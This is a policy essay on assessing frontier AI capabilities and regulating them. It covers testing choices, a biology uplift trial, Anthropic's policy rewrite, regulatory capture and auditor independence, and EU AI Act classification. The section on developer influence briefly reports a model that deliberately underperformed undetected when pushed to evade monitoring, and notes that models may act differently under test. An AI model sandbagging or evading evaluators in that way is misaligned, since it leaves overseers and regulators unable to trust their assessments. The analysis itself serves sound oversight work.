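An assessor first has to decide how much effort to allow the model. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast the cyber tasks that models can complete are getting longer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time at 8 months in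 November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. A regulator that planned around the November estimate would have been relying on an outdated figure three months later.

How an assessor counts successes matters as much. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its runs. One assessor reports a 30% success rate, while another gives the model ten attempts and sees at least one success 97% of the time. In Irregular's tests on ten multi-stage attacks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of them. A threshold based on what a model "can" do doesn't specify which figure to use. The higher figure is appropriate if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure would raise the alarm.

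Assessors may also misjudge which tasks are difficult. Irregular sorted its challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium ones but 39% of the hard ones. If a model had to solve a third of the challenges at a given level to be judged capable of it, GPT-6 Astra would have passed at the hard level and failed at the medium one.

Refusals are another problem, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails 30, it scores 70% by that method and 40% if refusals count as failures. Counting refusals as successes makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but nobody can compare two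 companies' scores without knowing how each treated refusals.

For weapons, the result also depends on the comparison group. Raman and colleagues advise assessors to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial against an appropriate base case. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous procedure with textbooks, 5% with the internet, 6% with the AI models already on sale and 7% with a new one. The new model raises the chance by 250% compared with textbooks, 40% compared with the internet and about 17% compared with existing models. An assessor who always compared new models with existing ones might never find a substantial increase, even though five successive increases of 17% would more than double the risk.

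Two companies can also treat equally capable models differently because their frameworks cover different dangers. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI has formal thresholds for cyber capability and had been treating models as High since February. Anthropic's policy has never had one, and the February version dropped even its references to cyber operations. A law with a single list of dangerous capabilities would remove this inconsistency, but better testing would not.

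### A controlled trial of help with biology

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in the laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

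The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would do so without AI and 27% with it. In fact, five people (6.6%) did so without AI and four (5.2%) with it.

The forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed with only the internet, so part of their mistake was about the difficulty of laboratory work, not about AI. Although the models had scored high on written biology tests, they did not help participants much in the laboratory. They often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

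The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

Even here, the result depended on which participants the assessors chose to count. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers had planned both analyses in advance and reported both, but a company with a product to release could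 report only the first.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and the participants had backgrounds like those described in Anthropic's lower threshold, so the trial is a rough check on the precaution Anthropic took in May 2025. If Anthropic had needed proof of danger before adding safeguards, these results would have been a reason not to add them. Under its actual policy, the results would have changed little, because an increase of up to 2.6 times was still plausible and someone could call that significant. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. They provided the laboratory and materials, and newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

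### Can developers influence the judgment?

Judgment is harder to game than a compute count in one respect, because a capability test would still detect what a distilled model can do. But a developer can influence the outcome in other ways, since it chooses many of the tests, decides when to run them and controls who has access to the model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Models may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

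OpenAI's Critical rating is evidence that companies don't always rate their models leniently. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards, and it could have waited for better evidence before announcing anything. But the rating did OpenAI limited harm, because the delay lasted only weeks and customers also learned from the rating that Astra was exceptionally good at security work. A rating that kept a product off the market for a year would be a much harder test of a company's honesty.

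Anthropic has said that it faced this problem itself. Under its earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026. Because this admission goes against the company's own interest, it is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. A company that judges its own models may only have to read an ambiguous test result favourably to stay below a threshold, whereas Nvidia had to redesign its chips to stay below the export limits.

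### Anthropic rewrites its own trigger

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause was competition. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, meaning that it dropped the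 commitment before it had to pause for any model.

The old trigger was weaker than it looked, because since its second version the policy had contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. The new version made this dependence on competitors explicit. It kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards as a firm commitment but turned stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, which would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In return, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

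In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. They also point out that Anthropic's reasoning is an argument for regulation, and that the company is doing less to obtain regulation than this reasoning calls for. This seems right. If no developer can reasonably stop alone, the threshold has to bind all of them, and none of them can decide whether it has been reached. Anthropic itself says its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case was good enough.

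Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, according to its list of revisions. A company that learns quickly has good reasons to revise its policy often, but outsiders can't easily tell revisions made for those reasons from ones made for convenience. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so a change to the voluntary policy does not automatically change what regulators can enforce. But under laws such as California's, the company writes that framework too.

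## Does discretion make regulators inconsistent or captured?

If developers shouldn't judge their own models, an official or an outside auditor has to do it. Two officials may reach different answers from the same evidence, which makes the law inconsistent. They may also side with the company every time. Better guidance and training can bring officials' answers closer together, but they won't help much if the officials hope to work for the company later.

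### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a repeated shift in regulation, away from the public interest and towards an industry's own, that the industry itself intends and causes. Helping an industry by mistake doesn't count, and neither does a policy that happens to benefit both companies and the public. Critics of regulation often use the word more broadly, for any decision that pleases an industry.

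Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest required, in terms that a critic could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. They should also show that the industry wanted this shift and did enough to plausibly cause much of it. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring the public interest by the goals in the statutes Congress has passed, which is another reason for an AI law to state its purpose.

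Few accusations meet this test. The most popular evidence is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one interested observer expected, not what the commission did. They compare such evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify investigating the son but not convicting him.

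Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new system. Suppose a safety law could be worth $10 billion a year to the public. If company influence cuts this to $4 billion, the capture is weak and the law is worth repairing. If that influence means the law costs the public $1 billion a year, the capture is strong, and repealing or replacing the law makes more sense. Carpenter and Moss expect some weak capture in most regulation, but the contributors to their book, who studied mostly American agencies, found that capture was far from complete.

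Capture usually starts with dependence. An AI developer knows much more about its models than any official, so a regulator that needs its cooperation has a reason not to annoy it. People who can test frontier models are scarce, and many learned their skills at the companies. An assessor paid by the company can lose a client by being strict. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may avoid offending a future employer, although a reputation for tough, expert work could also help them get hired.

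Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs during booms, and agencies seem to have found it harder over time to keep their staff. AI agencies are recruiting during a boom, so they should expect the same difficulty. But an official's move to a private job doesn't show that their earlier decisions were biased.

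### The same rules with different examiners

American banking offers a good test of whether officials apply identical rules consistently. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. Each examiner rates the bank's overall condition from 1 (sound) to 5, after looking at its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk.

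Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation as a natural experiment. The calendar decides who comes next, so federal examiners don't systematically see a bank at a worse moment than state examiners do. If their ratings still differ on average, the reason lies with the examiners. The main sample ran from 1996 to 2010 and covered banks with assets under $10 billion, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

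Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed those downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap appeared in every part of the rating but was widest for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank whose state examiners had been especially lenient was more likely to fail later.

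State examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy, and local unemployment explained more of the gap than any other factor Agarwal and colleagues considered. State agencies also had less money and expertise. The researchers found no evidence of corruption, such as examiners going easy on banks in the hope of being hired. An earlier version by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had attributed some of the gap to "regulatory capture by industry constituents", a phrase that doesn't appear in the 2013 abstract. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs isn't captured unless the banks brought about that leniency.

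AI regulators could differ for the same innocent reasons. California, New York and Illinois require nearly identical safety frameworks, but an agency in a state where developers employ many people has more reason to accept a thin one. The three states can't disagree much about which models are covered, because their statutes use the same numeric threshold. However, the banking study doesn't show that numeric rules would have produced better ratings, since both groups of examiners used judgment. The study also drew on thousands of banks, while there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a similar gap between AI regulators could go unnoticed for years.

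Before the 1994 law, state and federal regulators both supervised a bank in every period. The study found that supervision became significantly more lenient when they began taking turns, because the stricter regulator was absent half the time. If two agencies must assess AI developers, they should probably examine the same model at the same time.

### When companies hire their own auditors

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But among plants that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to measure most plants'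 pollution properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants (233, according to the research funder 3ie) and made four changes for them.

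- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit 29% of the time. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked compliant without looking too good. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,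 mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest plants.

These auditors misreported compliance with numeric limits, so a numeric threshold doesn't prevent capture if the person who takes the measurement depends on the company. AI developers count their own training compute, but an outsider can at least check that count against records.

Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. A second technician at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading, but two honest assessors of an AI model can disagree because they gave it different amounts of time or counted its refusals differently. Rechecking would work for AI only if the regulator first standardized such test methods, and it would need to revise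 them often, since Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

The audits that American AI companies have promised look more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

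Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The company has until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for its safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. An auditor could therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against. The companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves".

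Some auditors want stricter terms too. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell assessments and might gain from rules that keep out cheap competitors. Still, such undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than honest measurement cost.

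The EU has gone further in defining independence. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, is developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, says evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations had discussed the proposal in July, and some suggested changing the criteria for financial independence. The AI Office could use the scores to identify evaluators that earn most of their income from one developer. But those evaluators would still have an interest in repeat contracts if developers chose whom to hire.

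| Assessor | Who selects it | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Random assignment | A central pool, at a flat fee |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The AI company | Presumably the AI company |
| External evaluators under the EU AI Act | The developer, with scoring by the AI Office planned | Payer not specified in the AI Office's summary; the planned score covers financial independence |
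| The AI Office's own evaluation staff | The European Commission | The public, through the EU budget |

### Choosing what to inspect

Official inspectors in Gujarat also had discretion over which plants to visit, because the pollution regulator could not visit every plant as often as the law required. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested what would happen if the regulator made more visits but could not choose where the extra ones went.

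The experiment in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* covered 960 plants, of which 481 received additional inspections. Each of those plants was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. The additional inspections more than doubled the inspection rate, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did.

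When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used a model of these choices to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations based on the experiment, so it is less certain than a direct comparison would be. The regulator achieved this result with poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

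This is good evidence for letting a regulator decide where to inspect. The emission limits stayed the same throughout, so it provides little evidence for or against letting officials decide what counts as a violation.

AI regulators need to choose what to examine. The EU gained the power in August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a thorough evaluation takes six people two months, 36 people doing nothing else could complete 36 a year. Tens of models are likely to pass the EU's compute threshold, so dividing attention equally or at random would leave too little for the most dangerous ones.

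Targeting depends on information, though, and the AI Office may have less of it than the Gujarat regulator, whose inspectors could at least take their own readings. Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe, what testing is adequate and what is worth disclosing. A developer that describes its riskiest decision as a routine technical choice may never be inspected. Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgments arise. Developers would have to explain their decision at each point, and officials could then see which company was the outlier.

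Evaluators could also work inside the company. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January workshop on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders have much the same access as employees to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and incident records that a visitor would miss.

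But people who spend months with a team may start to see things its way. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The workshop will consider rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Gujarat's old system also had a form of rotation, with a three-year limit, but it failed because the plant chose the next auditor too. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

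### Companies lobby over numbers too

When a rule replaces judgment with a number, companies can still lobby over the number. For example, after companies and others objected to California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, legislators dropped its clause on models of equivalent capability and added a $100 million cost floor.

The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because companies wanted a narrower law and lobbied for one, and the bill then became narrower. It is harder to show that the change went against the public interest, since it would have exempted some capable models but also developers with small budgets. Other critics had objected too, so the companies may not have caused the change. The case was successful lobbying and possibly weak capture.

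A threshold that has stayed the same for years isn't proof of capture either. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms stopped wanting changes to a limit on cotton dust once they had met it, and he inferred that they valued the cost it imposed on newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public supports it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 has survived even though France and Germany wanted to raise it to help their companies, which fits slow procedure better than capture.

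A company that gets a numeric threshold raised benefits every time officials apply it, and even honest officials cannot correct the mistake afterwards. But the new figure is public, and opponents know when the legislature will vote on it. Outsiders may never find out that a company has won over an assessor, though the company may have to do so again for each model. Corporate influence over a threshold is therefore most dangerous when few people follow the vote or understand what the figure excludes, as with a technical change to how developers count compute.

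### How to limit discretion

A regulator can publish its reasons for each decision. If it clears one model and restricts a similar one, rivals and researchers can ask why. Reasons for clearing a model matter most, since a lenient decision otherwise leaves little trace. Some details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so regulators will have to withhold them. The European Commission has asked whether reports should mark what a developer has removed and state whether the removals affect the conclusions. That seems a sensible minimum, because a report with unmarked cuts could be more misleading than no report.

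Random selection works better for assigning auditors than for deciding what to inspect, because a company that can't pick its auditor can't shop for a lenient one. Regulators should mostly choose their own targets, as the 2018 study suggests, but a few random inspections would show them what their targeting misses. Assigning auditors at random requires several qualified auditors without ties to the company. The AI Office selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop, and some evaluators may already work for the developers they would have to assess.

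Pooled funding removes the auditor's fear of losing a client. Regulators could charge every large developer a levy, use it to pay auditors a fixed fee, and assign the audits themselves. Companies could still lobby together for a levy too small to pay for good audits, so the statute should set a minimum or tie the levy to the cost of the audits.

Rechecks deter false reports only if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a favourable report would secure an auditor $2 million in future business, and the regulator rechecks one report in five and always detects a false one. The auditor would expect to gain from lying unless getting caught cost it more than $10 million. Losing the right to audit any AI company might cost that much, but this deters lying only if the regulator is willing to ban an auditor when there are few others.

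Companies also need a way to appeal, because an official with unchecked power can punish a critic or favour a rival. But while a developer will appeal a decision that wrongly restricts its model, it has no reason to appeal one that wrongly clears it, and the people at risk may not know about the decision or have the right to contest it. An official who wants to avoid being overruled can therefore be lenient. A law could reduce the pressure to be lenient by letting a second public body demand a review of any clearance, with access to the evidence the developer gave the first.

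## How does the EU AI Act combine a number with the regulator's judgment?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations does not pose systemic risk, and it can designate a model trained with fewer as one that does. This compute threshold mainly determines who has to make the argument, which is the provider for a model above it and the Commission for a model below it.

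Articles 51 and 52 set out the procedure, which the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

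### A definition that moves

A general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission does not read this as a fixed level of ability.

Officials are supposed to assess capabilities with suitable tools, including benchmarks, but the Commission has not yet adopted the delegated act that would specify them. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed an assessment method to the Commission's research centre. The method would include precautions against companies that deliberately underperform. A group of experts would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the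 Commission would update the method every six months.

Without an official method, it is unclear how close to the leaders a model must be. A strict reading of "match" covers only models level with the best, while a looser reading might include models a few months behind. The definition also doesn't specify how many abilities must match, so it is unclear whether a model would qualify if it equaled the leaders at finding software flaws but trailed them at everything else.

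The category covers only general-purpose models, and the guidelines use another compute figure to identify those. The Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This figure is only an indication, and a model's range of abilities can override it either way. A model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the definition if it only transcribes speech or only forecasts the weather.

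The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models, which removes the easiest cases of over-inclusion. The provider of an enormous weather model, for example, never has to contest it. The providers with a reason to contest it will mostly have language models that are large but no longer among the most capable.

### Notice before training begins

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing resources before the main training run, the Commission's guidelines say that it expects providers to estimate the total compute before the run starts and to give notice then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model.

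The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider can work from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from its hardware. Suppose it plans to run 10,000 chips for 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the provider expects to use 40% of that capacity. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 5,000,000 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^25

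so it has to notify the Commission.

The guidelines also define a "model" broadly, to include everything its provider does to it after the main training run starts. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under this definition, a provider probably can't restart the compute count by distilling its own large model into a small one. Separate rules apply when a different company modifies the model.

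The guidelines require fewer providers to give notice than the Act does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the duty applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute its training took. Two footnotes in the guidelines limit it, for now, to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and to certain large modifications of models that already have such capabilities. This spares small companies from comparing their models with the leading ones, but it leaves the Commission to find capable small models by itself. It also means that a provider below the threshold could have duties under the Act before anyone has told it so, because the duties begin when a model meets the definition.

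### How a provider contests the presumption

In its notice, a provider may argue that, because of its model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The burden of proof is on the provider. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for what the provider knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, if the model doesn't exist yet, forecasts based on scaling laws. It strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The Commission will also consider the compute figure, including how far it exceeds the threshold.

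The Commission then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a phrase that also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act. It is unclear how demanding this test is. Calling a presumption into question sounds easier than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious from the evidence. Under the Act itself, the provider is supposed to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk, which sounds stricter.

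Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. It must give reasons for its decision either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for deciding, but contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties, so a slow decision takes up the provider's time and money without leaving the public unprotected.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the original information was seriously incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from when the model first met the requirement.

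### No systemic risk, or no high-impact capabilities?

Under Article 52(2) of the Act, a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. The Commission's guidelines let the provider argue instead that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission reasons that a model without those capabilities can't present systemic risk, because the Act defines that risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

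A provider therefore doesn't need to analyse its model's dangers at all if the model trails the leaders, but it has a much harder task if the model matches them. Under the guidelines, such a model might still present no systemic risk, but the provider can't use the most obvious argument, that its safeguards keep the risk low. It can use safeguards to meet its duty to reduce risk, but not to take the model out of the systemic-risk category. This is sensible, since the safeguards might fail or the provider might later remove them.

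Few arguments seem to remain. The guidelines' passage on contesting classification gives no example of a model that is as capable as the leading ones and still safe enough. A provider could perhaps cite limited reach, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* allows thresholds to take account of how many people a model may affect. But the Commission could reject that argument if the provider limits reach by selling only to vetted customers, because this is also a safeguard. Most disputes will probably be about capability.

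Comparing a model's scores with those of the most advanced models is easier than estimating how dangerous it is, but the comparison can give the wrong answer as those models improve. Suppose the best models of one year can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Two years later, a small company releases a model with the same ability, but by then the best models are far more capable. The new model therefore does not have high-impact capabilities, and under the guidelines its provider could leave the category, even if the help it gives is as dangerous as before. The Commission would also have trouble designating the model, because designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

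The Commission could avoid this by asking for evidence about dangerous abilities as well as overall rank. Article 52(2) seems to allow that, since it mainly requires a provider to prove that its model poses no systemic risk. The provider could still use the definition of systemic risk to argue against this reading, and a court might have to decide which reading is right.

### How the Commission designates a model

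The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60 (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can use one to open an investigation after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

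Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows an alert if a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or if it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The article on designation refers only to the first ground, although the second is more directly about classification. This probably matters little, because the European Commission can read an alert on either ground and then act on its own initiative.

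The Commission must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the text from a firm that represents AI companies in the EU, first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can also be indicated by the cost, time or energy used in training. Other criteria include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

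The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so it has the problem Diver found with lists of factors. Under its one numeric threshold, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

A model can therefore qualify through its reach. This fits badly with the guidelines' argument that systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, because a very popular model may have none. Even if a provider persuades the Commission that its model is less capable than the leading ones, the guidelines expressly allow the Commission to designate the model.

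The Commission may also designate a model if it is above the threshold and its provider failed to give notice. The duties then apply from when the model met the requirement, and the provider risks a fine. For a model designated under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider.

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A mistake in the original decision isn't a new reason, so a provider would have to go to court to correct one. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

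This procedure doesn't cover models that entered the category through the presumption. A provider whose arguments failed, or who never made any, has no stated way to request a reassessment once its model is no longer among the most advanced. Although the definition depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models, a model above 10^25 may have to stay in the category until the Commission raises the threshold or agrees to reconsider.

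| Step | Who has to make the case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model above 10^25 | Provider | Estimated training compute and how the provider calculated it |
| Contesting the presumption | Provider | Actual or forecast benchmark results, with details of the model's design and training |
| Designation after a missed notice | Commission | Evidence that the model met the requirement |
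| Designation under Annex XIII | Commission | Benchmarks, compute, autonomy, tools, number of users and the other criteria |
| Reassessment of a designated model | Provider | New reasons that have arisen since the decision |

### A model above the threshold

Suppose a company estimates that training its planned language model will take 2 × 10^25 operations. It has two weeks from making that estimate to notify the Commission, and it wants to contest the presumption. It has no model to test yet, so it submits a forecast. Its scaling analysis predicts that the model will average 71% on ten benchmarks, compared with 88% for the leading models.

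The company's compute figure also supports its case. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months after Grok 3, it would have exceeded 10^27 operations by late 2026. The company is using less than a fiftieth of that. The Commission might reply that better algorithms let a new model do more with the same compute, or that further training could close part of the gap. Still, the company's case looks strong with a forecast of 17 points behind the leaders.

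Suppose the Commission accepts it, and the finished model then scores 84%. The company has to notify the Commission again, because the decision was based on a much weaker model. The Commission must then decide whether a model four points behind the leaders "matches" them. If the model is as good as the leaders at carrying out cyberattacks, the average is a poor guide, and the Commission would seem right to reject the company's arguments. The Act allows this, but it doesn't specify in advance that one dangerous ability could be enough for a rejection.

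The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers expected few such cases. They chose 10^25 when few models had passed it, and the European Commission says the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models. The largest training runs are now far above that figure and the revision is delayed, so many models that pass it will be well behind the most advanced ones. Their providers could all make this company's argument, and the exception might become the norm. The Commission would then have to assess capabilities case by case, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

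### A model below the threshold

Suppose another company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. After release, the model matches the leading models on seven of ten benchmarks, including one for finding software flaws. It can work for hours with little supervision, and 14,000 business users in the EU have registered for it.

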